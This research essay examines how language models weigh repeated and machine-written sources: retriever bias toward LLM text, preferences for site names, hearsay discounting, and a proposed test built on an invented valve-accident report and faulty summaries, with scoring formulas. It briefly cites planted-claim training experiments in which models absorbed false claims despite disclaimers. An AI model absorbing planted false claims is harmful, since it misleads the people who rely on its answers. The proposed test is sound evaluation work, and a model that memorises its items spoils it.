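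Models discount hearsay a little. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) introduced the same sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", then asked how likely a related statement was. The 15 configurations tested included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the first wording, their probabilities moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points. The second wording reduced this shift by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15. The dataset gives only the direction in which a sentence should move the probability, not how far, so the results don't show whether this discount was large enough.

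### Whether search still favours machine-written text

A ranking program selects the documents a model reads when it searches the web. Many of these programs, called retrievers, compare embeddings of the question and of each passage. Earlier studies reported that retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same content. The latest results show that this depends on how developers train the retrievers.

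*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets containing both human passages and machine-written versions of them. Five retrievers had learned from examples of relevant passages, mostly from a large collection called MS MARCO. These five favoured the machine-written versions on all 14 datasets, although some differences were not statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results.

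The measure is human-written text's share of the top five places minus machine-written text's share, with higher places counting more. A score of −0.10 means machine-written text took 55% of the weighted places. The strongest preference among these five retrievers was −0.340, which corresponds to a machine-written share of about 67%.

Training causes much of this preference. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found that the retriever Contriever favoured human text before training on MS MARCO and machine-written text afterwards. Huang, Bi and colleagues also found that this training moved three retrievers, including Contriever, towards machine-written text, though on MS MARCO's own passages Contriever lost most, but not all, of its preference for human text. They suggest that passages labelled as relevant, like machine-written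 ones, tend to be more fluent and use more specific words than others, so retrievers learn to reward those features.

Fluency alone explains little of the preference for machine-written passages. Huang, Bi and colleagues found correlations no stronger than −0.033 between the perplexity of passages and their ranking scores. Xion and Nejdl separately found that perplexity predicted relevance about as well as chance. Length is not the main cause either, because the preference remained after the researchers made the machine-written passages longer. It shrank when they balanced the training examples or removed the part of the embedding associated with these features.

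A search tool built on a standard retriever may therefore place a chatbot's summary of the valve report above the report itself before the model has read either. None of this evidence shows how Google or another commercial search engine ranks pages today.

Models can also favour machine-written text when they make the final choice. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five older models chose between human and machine-written descriptions of the same items. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models showed no clear extra preference for their own writing (pooled estimate 1.9 percentage points, 95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

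This preference may not extend to factual questions. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compared models' answers after different programs had processed the retrieved documents. Text processed by language models seemed to have an advantage, but this disappeared once the versions kept the answer equally often. In a test of the valve report, every page should therefore contain the answer.

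Site names also affect which results models select. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the live web for products, hotels and papers. They compared pairs of results in which one met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other. When a model selected only one of the pair, it typically selected the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, and 2% of the time if the sites were reversed. The models also selected the same text more often when it was given a preferred site's name.

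### A test for the valve case

The following test measures whether a model continues to trust the report as more summaries repeat the same error. In this invented version of the valve accident, the failed valve came from either batch 41 or batch 47. The prompt states that both batches were equally likely before the investigation and that these investigators identify the right batch in 80% of cases. Their report names batch 41. A language model has written summaries of the report that all mistakenly name batch 47.

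The tester gives the model the report with 0, 1, 5 or 20 of these summaries and asks for the probability that batch 41 was at fault. In half of the prompts, each document has a provenance label. A labelled summary might look like this:

```
Document 4
Source: summary of document 1, written by ExampleModel 2

The failed valve came from batch 47...
```

With labels, the correct answer is 80% however many summaries there are, because a summary adds no evidence for a reader who already has the report. The test also needs a set of pages with accurate summaries of the report, to show whether a model becomes too confident when the pages agree. Another set, with accurate summaries of a second, equally reliable investigation that named batch 47, shows whether the model has just learned to ignore summaries. The correct answer for that set is 50%, because the second investigation cancels out the first.

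The table compares these answers with those of a model that counts every page as a separate investigation. Each investigation multiplies or divides the odds by 4 (0.8/0.2).

| Pages added to the report | Correct answer | Counting 1 page | Counting 5 pages | Counting 20 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of the report with the error | 80% | 50% | 0.4% | Almost 0% |
| Accurate summaries of the report | 80% | 94% | 99.98% | Almost 100% |
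| Accurate summaries of a second investigation | 50% | 50% | 0.4% | Almost 0% |

Prompts without labels have no single correct answer, because a page naming batch 47 could be based on its own investigation. The tester can use the unlabelled prompts to measure how much the labels help, but should compare only the answers to labelled prompts with the correct probabilities.

The test needs many accidents. A measured rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points with 200 accidents and about 2.5 points with 1,000. Each accident needs its own places, companies and batch numbers.

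### Controls for knowledge, length, order and style

The model must not be able to answer the questions without the report. Inventing the accidents mostly ensures this, and the tester can confirm it by asking each question without the report, which should produce an answer of about 50%. A published set of questions may enter later training data, so generating new accidents for each round is safer. Ahdritz and Kleiman noticed that models sometimes identified the invented facts as possibly fictional. Plausible names may help prevent this.

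Adding summaries also makes the prompt longer, and a model might miss the report for that reason alone. Every prompt should contain the report and twenty other pages of equal length, so a prompt with one summary would have nineteen unrelated pages and a prompt with five would have fifteen. An unlabelled page needs a line such as "Source: page supplied for this question" in place of the label, so that the labelled and unlabelled versions differ in information rather than length. In the main test, the report should be as long as a summary, and a separate variation should use a full-length report.

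The order of the texts can strongly affect which one a model chooses. In the runs that Żatuchin examined, models chose the first text anywhere from 11% to 92% of the time. Song and colleagues dealt with this by rotating each list of results until every item had appeared in every position. With 21 documents, that would take 21 times as many prompts. A tester can use fewer by putting the report first, in the middle and last equally often, shuffling the other pages, and asking about batch 47 instead of batch 41 in half of the prompts.

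To control for style, the tester can have one model write both the report and the summaries in the same plain format. The tester can then reverse the usual styles, so the report reads like a chatbot's answer and the summaries read like official documents. If the tested model then follows the official-sounding summaries, it is responding to tone rather than to the label.

The example label also combines two facts, that the page is a summary and that a machine wrote it. To separate them, the tester can label some summaries as written by a person and some reports as written by a model from the investigators' notes. Neither change should affect the answer if the prompt gives the same error rates.

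A last variation replaces the twenty summaries with one sentence stating that twenty summaries of the report name batch 47. If the model follows the report in this version but not when it sees all twenty summaries, the repeated text is probably causing the change.

How the tester asks for a probability also affects the answer. In Jhang's experiments, models asked for a single number often gave one below 5% or above 95%. Asking for five weighted estimates made such extreme answers less common in all 15 configurations, but in most of them it also made the models respond less to new information. The tester should use one method throughout and start a new conversation for every prompt so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

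### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is the share of prompts in which the model gives the report's batch a probability above 50%. Some failures have nothing to do with the summaries, so it is also useful to calculate a switching rate, as Ravikiran and Vohra did. Of the accidents on which the model favored the report's batch without summaries, this is the share on which it switched when summaries were added.

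A model can keep siding with the report while becoming much less sure of it. The second score therefore measures how much each page changes its confidence. If *p*₀ is the probability without summaries and *p*ₙ the probability with *n* of them, then:

weight per page = [logit(p₀) − logit(pₙ)] / (n × log 4)

Here logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The correct weight for summaries of the report is 0. A weight of 1 means that the model counts each summary as a full investigation. If the model's confidence falls from 80% to 60% after five faulty summaries, the logit falls from 1.39 to 0.41. The weight is then 0.98/(5 × 1.39), or 0.14, so the model counts each summary as about a seventh of an investigation. At the same rate, twenty summaries would lower its confidence to about 7%.

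The effect may vary by page, so the tester should calculate it separately for the first page, the next four and the last fifteen. For accurate summaries of the report, the sign of the difference reverses. For summaries of the second investigation, the page weights should sum to 1, whether there are one, five or twenty pages. The logit is infinite at 0% and 100%, so the tester also needs to limit probabilities to a fixed range, such as 1% to 99%.

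The third score is calibration. The tester randomly decides which batch was at fault, so that the report is right in 80% of accidents, without telling the model. The tester then compares the model's average confidence in its chosen batch with the share of its choices that are right. Suppose a model chooses the report's batch in five out of six accidents and the summaries' batch in the sixth. It will be right about 70% of the time, because 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.7. If it is 95% confident each time, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

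A model that always sides with the report can still be miscalibrated. If it is 95% confident, it is overconfident by 15 points, because the investigators are right only 80% of the time. The tester should also calculate calibration separately for each number and kind of page. Otherwise, overconfidence with accurate summaries and underconfidence with faulty ones could cancel out in the average.

### Why the results do not extend to training

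A model that passes this test can use a label when the report, the summaries and the label are all in its prompt. During training, it may encounter the report and its summaries millions of documents apart, often without labels. The planted-claim experiments by Slocum and colleagues showed that this difference can matter, because models that could identify a false document from its disclaimer still absorbed its claims in training.

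A model that fails the test has not necessarily double-counted sources in training either. Repeated text in a prompt affects one answer, while repeated text in a corpus changes the model's parameters, and a model could be more vulnerable to one kind of repetition than the other.

The test also measures only how far confidence moves from a known starting point, which is 50% for an invented accident. For a real accident, a model might start at 99% because its training data contained a thousand pages based on a single report. If its confidence then stayed at 99% as the tester added summaries, the model would get a perfect weight of 0 despite having counted the report far too often.

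Finding that mistake requires access to the training data. A researcher could search an open corpus, such as the one behind Olmo 3, for two groups of claims that appear on similar numbers of pages, with one group resting on more investigations than the other. If the model were equally confident in both groups, that would suggest its confidence depended on the number of pages rather than the number of investigations. The researcher would have to trace the pages to their sources to form the groups, and check that the claims in both were equally plausible to begin with.
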